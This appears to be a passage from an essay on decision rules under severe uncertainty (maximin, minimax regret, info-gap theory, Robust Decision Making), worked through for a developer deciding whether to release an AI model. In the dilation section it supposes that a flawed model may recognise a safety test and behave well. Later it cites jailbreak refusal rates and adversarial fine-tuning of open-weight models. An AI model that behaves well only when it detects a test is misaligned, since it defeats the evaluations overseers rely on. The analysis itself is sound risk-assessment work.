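The developer should release with safeguards. Holding has the better worst case, but if the risk turned out to be 0.2%, it would be 8 units worse than the best choice. Releasing with safeguards is at most 3 units worse. The table gives only the two ends of the range because, when values change in proportion to *p*, the largest regret is always at one end.

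The economist Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to public policy decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment whose benefits are uncertain. He found that the rule often favours treating only some patients. Similarly, if benefits and harms here are proportional to the number of customers, a safeguarded release to five-sixths of them has a regret of 2.5 at both ends of the range, slightly better than releasing to everyone.

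Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain how to find the beliefs under which such a choice would also have the highest expected value. For the five-sixths release, the developer would have to believe there was a 69% chance that *p* was 5% and a 31% chance that it was 0.2%. A developer that finds those odds absurd has a reason to doubt the rule's result, even though applying the rule didn't require stating any odds.

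### The missing upper bound

The test in the release example set no upper limit on *p*. If the developer allowed for every value up to 100%, the largest regrets would be 990 for open release, 193 for release with safeguards and 8 for holding. The developer would then hold the model under either rule. To reach a different decision, it would need an upper bound from another source.

| Upper bound on *p* | Choice under maximin | Choice under minimax regret |
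|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release with safeguards | Open release |
| 3% | Release with safeguards | Release with safeguards |
| 5% | Holding | Release with safeguards |
| 10% | Holding | Holding |

When the upper bound on *p* is above about 4.2%, the largest regret of a safeguarded release is 200 times the bound, minus 7. The largest regret of holding is 8. The two are equal when the bound is 7.5%, so a developer using minimax regret should switch to holding if it thinks *p* could be higher than that.

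Under maximin, the developer picks whatever would be best if *p* were at the upper bound. The lower end of the range makes no difference, so a finding that *p* is higher than 0.2% can't change the choice unless it also leads the developer to raise its upper bound. Under minimax regret, the same finding can change the choice. If the developer had thought that *p* could be anywhere from 0 to 8%, the largest regret would have been 9 for safeguards and 10 for holding. Learning that *p* is above 0.2% reduces the largest regret for holding to 8, so the developer should switch from safeguards to holding.

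Planners in other fields have faced the same dependence on extremes. In 2015, National Grid applied minimax regret to 19 scenarios to recommend how much electricity generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20, and arrived at 47.8 gigawatts. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) shows that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined this figure. National Grid could have changed any of the other 17 without affecting the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. It avoided assigning probabilities to the scenarios, but it had to decide how extreme a scenario to include, and that choice was about as hard to justify as the probabilities would have been.

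### Where an upper bound could come from

Physical limits are the firmest source of bounds, when they apply. Suppose only five groups in the world had the equipment to cause a severe incident, and none had more than a 1% chance of doing so in a year. Then *p* could be at most 5%. The number of groups might be well established, but the 1% is another estimate. The number would also become outdated if a new model helped people cause an incident without the equipment.

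Incident records can provide a statistical bound. If 59 comparable models had each been in use for a year without a severe incident, the developer could be 95% confident that *p* was below 5%, assuming that the models had the same risk and that incidents were independent. If people would recognise only half of such incidents as caused by a model, the bound would rise to 10%, and the developer should hold the model under either rule. A record also applies only to similar models, so if a directional finding indicates that a new model is riskier than its predecessors, their record can't provide an upper bound for it.

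*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) describes a case in which finding nothing can be weak evidence that a risk is gone. In 2012 people found an invasive crayfish in a Swedish waterway, and trial fishing the next summer caught no more. But experts thought such fishing had only a 10% to 50% chance of detecting crayfish that were there. If the chance that some remained was between 10% and 90% before the search, Bayes' rule puts it between about 5% and 89% after the search found nothing.

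The third source is experts, who can be asked for the highest and lowest values they consider plausible, as in the crayfish study. The ranges in that study were narrow enough to rule out several drastic options, such as draining the water and dredging, because these did badly across their whole range. But the experts gave poison combined with draining a 100% chance of success, with no range. Psychologists have often found that people give ranges that are too narrow, and experts on AI risk can't check theirs against past catastrophes. Experts also disagree, as when Zvi put the risk from new biological weapons above the high end of Anthropic's range. The developer can use the highest figure that any expert gives, but then the decision depends on the most pessimistic expert alone.

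Further testing may not help a developer that starts with no bound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem *belief inertia*. If some members of the committee are certain that a model is dangerous and others are certain that it is safe, ordinary evidence won't move either group, and the range stays as wide as before. Walley answered that a set representing complete ignorance has little practical use, but that one excluding only the most extreme beliefs can still lead to reasonable conclusions.

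Even a well-supported upper bound on *p* is imprecise. Evidence too weak to support a single value of *p* is probably also too weak to put the bound at 7.4% rather than 7.6%. For most purposes this doesn't matter, but under minimax regret those two bounds lead to different choices. The developer can at least publish the 7.5% switching point along with its bound, so that a reviewer only has to judge whether *p* could be higher than 7.5%. If the developer can't defend any bound, it could instead ask how much error each option would tolerate, as in robust satisficing.

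### Whether maximin is too cautious

If the developer's upper bound is 3.6%, a safeguarded release is worth −0.2 at worst and 6.6 at best. Under maximin the developer should hold the model, giving up a possible gain of 6.6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. Anderson and Zachary describe a more general form of the problem, in which one scenario is disastrous whatever the planner does. Maximin then favours the option that does slightly better in that scenario, even if it does much worse in every other.

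Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. This advantage is small, and the problems did not include rare catastrophes, so the result is weak evidence about which rule is better for AI releases.

A defender of maximin can reply that the rule is only as cautious as the set of probabilities it is applied to. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested in 1982 rating each probability by how reliable it is and ignoring those below some cut-off. The developer might drop the values above 3% because hardly any evidence supports them, and would then release with safeguards. But the developer has to choose the cut-off, and researchers have offered little guidance on how wide such a set should be, as Blesch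 and Eisenhauer (2021) note. Their paper, *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, proposes testing rules with different degrees of caution against every possible state of the world before seeing the data. This would show the developer how much benefit each degree of caution gives up when the risk is low, but the developer would still need a criterion for weighing that loss against protection when the risk is high.

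### Regret and the list of options

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others is best. Suppose the upper bound is 10%, so the largest regret is 13 for releasing with safeguards and 8 for holding, and the developer should hold. Someone then proposes a reckless but lucrative release, worth 20 − 2000*p*. It would be worth 16 if *p* were 0.2%, which raises the largest regret for holding to 16 but leaves the figure for safeguards at 13. The developer rejects the reckless release, because its largest regret is 180, but should now release with safeguards instead of holding.

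Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is the clear best in at least one scenario can become the minimax regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. They warn that firms could exploit this when they submit projects to a planner. An AI company that writes its own list of options has the same opportunity. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out that this never happens with maximin, because adding or removing an option leaves the order of the others unchanged.

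Minimax regret can be partly defended. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding a dominated option can't change a minimax regret choice, so a company couldn't use one as a decoy. The reckless release can change the choice because it would be the most profitable option if *p* were very low. A company could reasonably say that it would regret missing that profit, but the option shouldn't be on the list if the company would never release the model that way, whatever a test showed. Fixing the list before the test and having an outsider review it would make manipulation harder.

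### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) objects to imprecise probability itself. He imagines someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. She knows in advance that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

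Bet A on its own has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Refusing each bet is therefore E-admissible, so Levi's rule allows her to refuse both and miss a certain gain. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that. A rule could prevent this by making her bet as if the chance were 45%, the midpoint, but then she might as well have had a precise probability from the start. Another rule could require her to accept B if she has refused A. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, B offers her the same prospects whether or not she refused A. He concludes that rational people always have precise probabilities.

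Elga later conceded, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that maximin escapes the argument if the person looks ahead. She can foresee that after accepting A she would also accept B, because that guarantees $5, and that after refusing A she would also refuse B. So she accepts A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend the more permissive rules, arguing that a rule can be legitimate even if it allows someone to refuse both bets.

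The practical danger is greater for companies, where different people often make the two decisions. Suppose one team considers a project that pays off if risk is low, another considers one that pays off if risk is high, and the payoffs match Elga's bets. If each team applies maximin to its own project, both will reject their projects, and the company will miss the certain gain from doing both. To avoid this, someone has to evaluate the projects together.

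Lim and Park show that someone who picks the best plan by a worst-case or regret rule may want to abandon it when new evidence arrives between decisions. They give the example of a regulator that publishes its conditions for approving a drug, then rejects one that met them all. An AI developer that announces in advance how it will respond to each test result could similarly be tempted to abandon its plan once it sees the results.

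### When a test widens the range

Learning something can widen a set of probabilities, which philosophers call *dilation*. In an example from Roger White, someone writes a statement you know nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He paints over the coin so that you can't see which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the statement facing up. The coin has landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false, and you have no idea how likely it is to be true. Your probability for heads was exactly 50% before the toss, and now it could be anything from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up.

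A safety test can have this effect if nobody knows how accurate it is. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a hidden flaw, and that *p* is 5% if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't. The mean of *p* is 2.6%, so release with safeguards is the best option, worth 1.8. The developer then considers a test that might be right anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time, because a flawed model may recognise it and behave well. After either result, the chance of a flaw will be somewhere between 10% and 90%, and the mean of *p* between about 0.7% and 4.5%. A safeguarded release is worth about −2 at the top of that range, so the developer should hold under maximin.

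The developer can work out beforehand that it can make a release worth 1.8 if it skips the test, but will hold the model and get nothing if it runs the test. Under maximin, it should therefore give up as much as 1.8 to avoid the test. Elga mentions this kind of result as a drawback of maximin, and it would be a serious one for a safety policy. Under minimax regret, the developer would release with safeguards both before and after the test, so in this case it would have no reason to avoid the test.

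One reply to the general worry about dilation, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that each committee member updates correctly, and they come to disagree because they had different views about what the evidence would mean. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines two ways to avoid dilation: changing the rule for updating or restricting which sets of probabilities count as reasonable. The developer in the example can restrict its set of probabilities if it has evidence about the test. If it knew the test was right at least half the time, a bad result would put the chance of a flaw between 50% and 90%, and a good one would put it between 10% and 50%. The range would still widen, but the two results would now point in opposite directions.

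## Robust satisficing

A developer that can't defend an upper bound on *p* can use *robust satisficing*. It must first set the lowest value it would accept, then work out how high *p* could be before each option fell below that value. It then chooses the option that stays acceptable at the highest *p*.

### From Simon's satisficing to info-gap theory

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term *satisficing* in the 1950s. He described someone who sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. A person selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 instead of waiting for a better one. Simon's case for satisficing was based on the limits of human thinking, so someone with unlimited time and memory would still do better to find the best option.

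Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, applied satisficing to a different problem, in which the decision maker lacks information that no amount of thinking could supply. His *info-gap decision theory* has four components:

- an estimate of the uncertain quantity
- a series of nested sets around the estimate, each containing every value within a certain error *h*, so that a larger error gives a larger set
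- a requirement *r*, the lowest acceptable result
- a *robustness function*, which gives the largest error at which an option still meets *r*

For an option *q*, the function is

robustness of *q* at *r* = the largest *h* for which the worst result of *q*, over all values within *h* of the estimate, is at least *r*

The decision maker picks the option with the highest robustness. Simon's house seller stops at the first acceptable offer, but someone using info-gap theory compares all the options.

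### How wrong the estimate can be

In the release example, the developer's estimate of *p* is 0.2%, and a test has shown that the true figure is higher. The developer therefore considers only upward errors, and the set for an error *h* runs from 0.2% to 0.2% + *h*. Both kinds of release lose value as *p* rises, so the worst result in each set is at its upper end.

Open release is worth 10 − 1000*p*, so it meets *r* as long as *p* is no higher than (10 − *r*)/1000. Release with safeguards meets *r* as long as *p* is no higher than (7 − *r*)/200. Holding is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so it meets *r* only if *r* is zero or less.

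Suppose the developer needs a value of at least 2. Open release meets this requirement if *p* is at most 0.8%, and release with safeguards meets it if *p* is at most 2.5%. The robustness, measured from the estimate, is 0.6 percentage points for open release and 2.3 for release with safeguards. Open release would still meet the requirement if the true risk were 4 times the estimate, and release with safeguards would if it were 12.5 times the estimate. The developer should therefore release with safeguards.

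| Requirement *r* | Open release meets it up to | Safeguards meet it up to | Holding | Most robust option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3.5% | Always meets it | Holding |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.5% | Fails | Release with safeguards |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1% | Fails | Release with safeguards |
| 6.25 | 0.375% | 0.375% | Fails | Tie between the two releases |
| 7.5 | 0.25% | Fails | Fails | Open release |

The two releases are equally robust when *r* is 6.25, the value of both at the switching point of 0.375%. If the developer requires more than that, open release is more robust. At 7.5, only open release meets the requirement, because release with safeguards is never worth more than 7.

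The developer now asks how wrong its estimate can be before its choice fails the requirement, rather than how large the risk is. It can answer this without an upper bound on *p*, but it still has to judge whether that margin of error is large enough. At a requirement of 2, for example, it should ask whether anything could have made the risk more than 12.5 times its estimate. Filters that had been off for months might have done so, though a weak harness might not.

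### Choosing the requirement

The choice of *r* determines the decision. The developer should hold the model if *r* is zero or less, release it with safeguards if *r* is between 0 and 6.25, and release it openly if *r* is between 6.25 and 8. Above 8, no option meets the requirement even if the estimate is right. A small change in wording, from "we must not expect a loss" to "we must expect some gain", therefore changes the decision from holding the model to releasing it with safeguards.

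A demanding requirement also leads to the riskiest option. A developer that insists on 7.5 should release openly, although it would miss its target if *p* were above 0.25%, only 0.05 percentage points above the estimate. Open release is the most robust option here only because the others can't reach the target at all, so it would be sensible to question the target. The developer could also demand a minimum robustness, for instance by refusing to release unless it would still meet its target if *p* were ten times the estimate. That margin wouldn't come from the test, so the developer would have to state and defend it.

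The most robust option also depends on what the requirement measures. Suppose the developer requires only that expected harm be at most 2 units a year, without considering benefits. Open release meets this limit up to a *p* of 0.2% and release with safeguards up to 1%, but holding causes no harm at any *p*, so it would be the most robust option under every such limit. A developer can use a limit on harm alone as a condition for release, but if it maximised robustness against that limit, it would never release anything.

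Because the choice depends heavily on *r*, the developer can publish the whole table, not just the row it used. A reviewer who disagrees with the requirement can then see which other requirements would have led to the same choice.

The directional finding does not change the choice. Before the test, the developer might have thought that *p* could be below 0.2%, but a lower *p* would never make either release miss the requirement. At *r* = 2, it should have planned a release with safeguards even before the test. The finding only gives it reason to think that it has used up some of its margin. A test with a different reference value could rule out options. If *p* turned out to be above 0.8%, open release would no longer qualify, and if it were above 2.5%, the developer would have to accept a lower value or find a new option.

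### The case for robust satisficing as a standard

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue that robust satisficing is often the right way to decide, not just a shortcut for people who can't do the calculations. Simon thought an ideal reasoner should maximise, but they reply that greater intelligence would not help if the probabilities cannot be known.

They give the example of a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between two American colleges, Brown and Swarthmore. Suppose Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one. If one leaves Brown, the student can still study the subject there. The student doesn't need to estimate how likely any departure is to see that Brown can withstand more of them.

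Schwartz and colleagues also argue that invented probabilities can do harm. They suggest that bankers before the 2008 financial crisis may have gone wrong less by underestimating rare events than by pretending that those events had meaningful probabilities. Sellers of mortgage debt assumed that defaults were uncorrelated, when nobody knew how they were correlated. Schwartz and colleagues add that options with similar estimated values may differ greatly in robustness. In the release example, the two releases are worth 8 and 6.6 at the estimate, but at *r* = 2 one tolerates almost four times as much error as the other.

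They call the worst-case approach "a kind of cousin" of robust satisficing. The worst-case approach requires the decision maker to know how bad things could get, which may be impossible. With no upper bound on *p*, a developer using maximin should hold the model, while one using robust satisficing with a requirement of 2 should release it with safeguards.

In his lecture notes, *Paradox of Choice* (2018), Ben-Haim describes robust satisficing as a proxy for the probability of survival. The release example shows why this can be true. Release with safeguards meets a requirement of 2 at every *p* up to 2.5%, which includes every *p* at which open release meets it. It is therefore at least as likely as open release to meet the requirement, whatever probabilities are assigned to the values of *p*, so the developer can compare the two options on this point without assigning any.

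This argument is strongest when only survival matters. An animal that needs a certain amount of food to live through the winter gains little from a surplus, and it dies whether it falls short by a little or a lot. But the size of a shortfall matters to a developer and to the public. Suppose *r* is 6.4. Open release meets it for *p* up to 0.36%, and release with safeguards for *p* up to 0.3%, so open release is more robust. But if *p* is actually 5%, open release is worth −40 and release with safeguards −3, and robust satisficing treats both as failures.

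### RAND's Robust Decision Making

Around 2000, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND, an American research organisation, developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), a method for problems with many uncertain quantities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning around a best-estimate future. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails.

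David Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to study whether governments that tax carbon should also subsidise energy-efficient technology. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe the steps:

1. Robalino and Lempert built a simulation in which many different energy users decide how much energy to consume. Their decisions affect the economy and the climate policy's results, which in turn affect later decisions.
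2. They chose three policies to compare: a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. They used data and theory to limit the simulation's inputs. They could fix some inputs precisely, such as the pre-industrial concentration of carbon dioxide, at 280 parts per million. For others they had only a range. The elasticity of economic growth with respect to energy costs, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.
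4. The possible combinations were far too numerous to test, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 that would represent the rest.
5. They identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those and held the others at their average values.
6. For each policy in each scenario, they calculated the regret relative to the best of the three.
7. They looked for the conditions that favoured each policy. Adding a subsidy could work better than the tax alone if energy users had varied preferences and one of two other things was true: either the new technologies became much more cost-effective at scale, or people learned about them by adopting them.

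Analysts then search the full range of inputs for cases that would overturn the recommendation. If they find any, they can revise the policies and repeat the analysis.

Robalino and Lempert also examined how the better policy depended on two probabilities: that climate change would do great damage, and that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. A government could therefore choose a policy without knowing either probability exactly, much as the developer in the release example can choose once it knows which switching points *p* lies between.

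Unlike info-gap theory, RDM has no central estimate, and its scenarios are spread over the whole range the analysts consider plausible. It also doesn't choose a policy automatically. Lempert and his colleagues have said that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to consider. But they recommend looking for policies that perform reasonably well across a wide range of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether that recommendation is justified.

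### Counting futures and counting votes

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Someone has to decide how to count futures before saying that a policy does well in "most" of them.

Suppose the developer considers values of *p* from 0.2% to 5%, with a requirement of 2. Release with safeguards meets the requirement up to 2.5%, which is 48% of the range in percentage points. If the developer counts in doublings instead, so that going from 0.2% to 0.4% counts the same as going from 2% to 4%, the share is 78%. Counting either way amounts to assuming that *p* is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. In 1972 Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues similarly acknowledged that their own measure of robustness gave the same result as treating all outcomes as equally likely and scoring each one 1 if acceptable and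 0 if not.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer for when analysts count probability estimates instead of futures. If the evidence is too weak to single out one estimate, perhaps none of them is correct, and the rational response is to keep the whole set. The share of estimates that favour a policy would then not be the probability that the policy is right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because RDM researchers often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The answer is even harder to use when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen. It also wouldn't help the developer in the release example, because the developer treats *p* as a fact about the model that better tests could reveal.

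The developer needs a way to count cases only when each option succeeds in some cases where the other fails. It isn't needed if one option succeeds in every case where another does, as release with safeguards does at *r* = 2.

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust option should be satisfactory in many cases rather than the best in many. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad compare his rule to an election in which each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing is more like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

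Approval voting avoids splitting the vote among similar options. If evenly spaced values of *p* from 0.2% to 5% are treated as voters, release with safeguards is best for 65% of them, holding for 31% and open release for 4%, so under Starr's rule the developer should release with safeguards. But if the developer lists three slightly different filter settings as separate options, each best for about a third of the values where safeguards were best, each setting gets about 22% of the vote and holding wins, although the developer has learned nothing about the risk. Under approval voting with a requirement of 2, each setting would still get the vote of almost every value up to 2.5%, and holding would get none.

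This protection depends on a fixed requirement. RDM analysts usually call a result satisfactory if its regret is small, and regret can change when someone adds an option to the list. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have a regret of zero, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

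They do not conclude that robust satisficing is correct. Approval voting may be better than naming one favourite, but other voting methods need no threshold and might be better still. No one can check how well robust satisficing has worked for long-term policy, because the results take decades to appear. They also note that meeting a requirement should not by itself justify a choice. For example, if the developer knew that *p* was below 3%, holding and release with safeguards would both meet a requirement of zero at every possible *p*. But release with safeguards would be worth at least 1 unit more, so holding would be a mistake.

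### A target with a penalty for error

In operations research, Long, Sim and Zhou's *Robust Satisficing* develops a version of the idea that accounts for how far an option falls short. The paper deals with decisions based on limited past data. For example, an investor who picks the portfolio that would have done best over the last five years will often be disappointed, because its returns in those years were partly luck.

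One remedy is to protect against every probability distribution within some distance of the data, but the investor then has to choose the distance. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2022) describes a model by Long, Sim and Zhou in which the investor chooses a target instead. The model also has a penalty function, which measures how far the uncertain quantity departs from its expected value. The aim is to find a decision whose result stays as close to the target as possible when the data are misleading.

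A simple version for the release example limits the shortfall to

*r* − value of the option ≤ *k* × error in *p*

and picks the option with the smallest *k* that works for every upward error. Open release loses 10 units for each percentage point that *p* rises, and release with safeguards loses 2. Over large errors, *k* is close to those figures.

Under the penalty version, the developer should release with safeguards if its target is 6.4, because the shortfall with safeguards grows much more slowly once they miss the target. Under info-gap theory it should release openly, because open release can take a slightly larger error before it misses the target. With the penalty, the developer should release openly only if its target is above 6.6, which is more than safeguards provide even when the estimate is right. If the target is zero or less, it should hold, since holding never falls short.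 The choice still depends on the target, but the developer now also takes the size of the loss into account.

In a computational study of investment portfolios, Ramachandra and colleagues found that their extension of the method could do significantly better than standard approaches, including Harry Markowitz's well-known model. They also report that related methods have generally beaten robust optimisation on well-known machine-learning data sets when researchers tuned each method by testing it on data they had set aside. An AI developer can't tune its target this way because it has no record of past AI catastrophes to test it on.

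### Sniedovich's criticism

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proves that the theory's robustness model is a form of maximin, though Ben-Haim had presented the theory as radically different from earlier ones.

The proof changes what the decision maker is trying to maximise. It uses a game in which the developer names an option and an error that it claims the option can tolerate. An opponent then picks the worst *p* within that error. The developer scores the size of the error if the option still meets *r*, and zero if it doesn't. With safeguards and a requirement of 2, the developer can claim an error of 2.3 percentage points. The opponent picks a *p* of 2.5%, the option is worth exactly 2, and the developer scores 2.3. If the developer claims 2.4 points, the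 opponent picks 2.6% and the developer scores zero. The best it can score with open release is 0.6. Each option's best score is its robustness, so the developer's maximin choice is the most robust option. Sniedovich gives a shorter proof in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis* (2011).

Ben-Haim had argued that info-gap theory can't be maximin because it sets no limit on the error and so has no worst case. The proof answers that argument, because each claim in the game sets its own limit. But the two methods can still lead to different decisions, even though they share a mathematical form. The developer should hold under ordinary maximin, which maximises the worst value, but release with safeguards under the game, which maximises the tolerated error.

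Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap analysis is *local*, meaning that it examines only the area around the estimate. He proves that the robustness of the best option does not depend on the size of the full range of possibilities, provided that the range extends beyond the tolerated error. The developer gets the same limit of 2.5% whether *p* could reach 5% or 100%. Yet info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, where the estimate is probably poor and may be far from the truth. Sniedovich (2012) identifies the robustness measure with the *radius of stability*, an older tool that engineers use to study small disturbances around a known value.

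He illustrates the problem with an investor who divides one unit of money between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10. If the investor estimates that the assets will be worth 16 and 14 per unit, the most robust choice is to put three-fifths in the first. The investor then still reaches 10 as long as the true values are within a distance of about 7.2 from the estimates. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust choice is an even split, which allows a distance of about 14.1. Because the most robust split depends on the estimates, an investor with no good reason to prefer one pair of estimates has no good reason to prefer one split.

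Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives another example, with two options. One meets the requirement near the estimate but fails almost everywhere else. The other fails in a band fairly close to the estimate but succeeds over most of the remaining range. Info-gap theory ranks the first option as more robust.

Defenders reply that a poor estimate can still be the best one available, so it is useful to know how far it can be wrong. They also see the analysis as a way to organise judgement, not a substitute for it. The dispute lasted well into the next decade. The ecologists Mark Burgman and Helen Regan defended the theory, and Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, repeated that the theory's central model reinvented the radius of stability.

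Sniedovich accepts that local analysis can work when solid data support the estimate, but says the uncertainty is then not severe. Part of the disagreement is about what a user may claim. A developer can correctly say that release with safeguards is worth at least 2 for any *p* up to 2.5%, but calling the release "robust" without stating that limit would wrongly imply that the developer had considered everything that might happen.

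### One uncertain quantity or several

The local objection is much weaker in the release example, because *p* is the only uncertain quantity and a higher *p* only makes releases worse. Once an option fails, it fails at every higher *p*, so the developer can't overlook a distant region where it succeeds again. The estimate also has little effect on the comparison. If it were 0.1% or 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the limits at *r* = 2 would still be 0.8% and 2.5%, and release with safeguards would still be more robust.

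The objection applies again when several estimates may be wrong. Suppose the developer is also unsure how well its safeguards work. Let *d* be the harm from an incident under release with safeguards. The developer estimates *d* at 200, but it could be as high as 1000 if the safeguards failed completely. Release with safeguards is now worth 7 − *dp*, so it meets a requirement of 2 if *dp* is at most 5. Open release has no safeguards to fail, so it still meets the requirement if *p* is at most 0.8%.

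To calculate robustness, the developer has to compare errors in *p* with errors in *d*. It might allow for both estimates being too low by the same factor. Open release is then more robust, because it fails when *p* is 4 times its estimate, while safeguards fail when each figure is about 3.5 times its estimate.

But the developer may have tested its safeguards thoroughly and trust its estimate of *d* more. Suppose it treats a 100% error in *p* as comparable to a 25% error in *d*. Release with safeguards then meets the requirement until *p* is about 5.7 times its estimate and *d* about 2.2 times. Open release still fails when *p* is 4 times its estimate, so release with safeguards is more robust. Only the scale for comparing the errors has changed, not the model or the requirement. The philosopher Jan Sprenger, whom Sniedovich discusses in a later entry of his *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap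 decision theory* (2011), also thought the way of measuring error was likely to affect the outcome.

The ranking again depends on the starting estimate. If the developer returned to equal factors but estimated *d* at 150 instead of 200, release with safeguards would tolerate a factor of about 4.1 and become the more robust option. The more robust option is also no longer necessarily the one more likely to meet the requirement. If *p* is 0.7% and *d* is 900, open release meets the requirement and release with safeguards does not. If *p* is 1% and *d* is 200, the reverse is true. Which option is more likely to succeed therefore depends on how likely these cases are.

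An RDM analyst could avoid the central estimate by testing combinations from the whole range. Suppose she spaces them evenly, with *p* from 0.2% to 5% and *d* from 200 to 1000. Safeguards meet the requirement in about 17% of combinations and open release in 12.5%. If she stops at a *p* of 0.8%, open release meets it in every combination and safeguards in about 86%. Which option does better therefore depends on the upper bound for *p*, which the developer was unable to defend. Without counting combinations, the analyst can still usefully report that safeguards miss the requirement when *dp* is above 5. The developer can then investigate whether its safeguards could fail badly while the risk is also high.

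### Use on AI risk

Mogensen and Thorstad list AI as one of the long-term threats that make better decision methods important, but they do not apply robust satisficing to it. In 2010, Schwartz and colleagues listed about twenty uses of info-gap theory, including protecting endangered species, setting monetary policy and inspecting shipping containers. None deals with risk from advanced AI, but companies had no frontier models to assess at the time. The closest use is designing neural networks that diagnose faults in machines. More recently, Ziosi and colleagues judged that alternatives to cost-benefit analysis remained largely untested on frontier AI.

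Anthropic's estimate for new kinds of biological weapons, which multiplies several rough chances, would suit an RDM analysis. An analyst could vary each chance over its plausible range, add the possibility that filters fail, and report which combinations would change the decision to release. The high end of Anthropic's range may be 400 times the low end. The safeguarded release in the example tolerates a 12.5-fold error in *p* when the requirement is 2 and only *p* is uncertain. A developer starting from the low end of a range as wide as Anthropic's would need a much larger margin to cover the whole range.

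## Choosing the comparison and repeating it

The procedures so far assume that the developer already has a finding, such as a test showing that *p* is above 0.2%, and has to decide what to do about it. But the developer can often choose what to compare *p* against, and may be able to run more than one test. A well-chosen comparison can settle a decision that another would leave open, and a series of comparisons can be used to estimate the size of the risk.

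### Testing against the switching point

The developer's old assumption of 0.2% is a poor reference value because the best option doesn't change there. Suppose the developer thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%. If a test shows that *p* is above 0.2%, it could still be 0.3%, where open release is best, or 1%, where release with safeguards is best. Testing whether *p* is above the switching point of 0.375% distinguishes between these two values.

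| What the developer learns before release | Average value of its best choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.07 |
| Whether *p* is above 0.2% | 6.80 |
| Whether *p* is above 0.375% | 7.00 |
| The exact value of *p* | 7.00 |

The last two rows are equal because the best option depends only on whether *p* is above or below the switching point. If *p* could also be above 3.5%, the developer would need a second comparison at that value. A developer that worries about tests reading too low might set its reference value somewhat below the switching point, as some safety policies do with early-warning levels.

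Developers often compare a new model with the previous one, because they can run the same tests on both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra relies heavily on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better aligned and harder to misuse, but its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when people tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost a factor of five. But Astra, like Mythos Preview, is also much better at hacking than its predecessor, and if each successful request did five times as much harm, the two changes would roughly cancel out. Even if we knew how much more harm each request did, this comparison would only tell us whether Astra is more or less risky than Sol.

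An earlier model is a more useful reference if it is already known to be above or below a threshold. OpenAI used one this way in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. They then compared it with OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability level in both areas. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was evidence that it was below "High" too, and nobody had to measure how far below. If it had done better, the comparison would not have shown whether it had reached "High", because a model can beat o3 and still be below that level.

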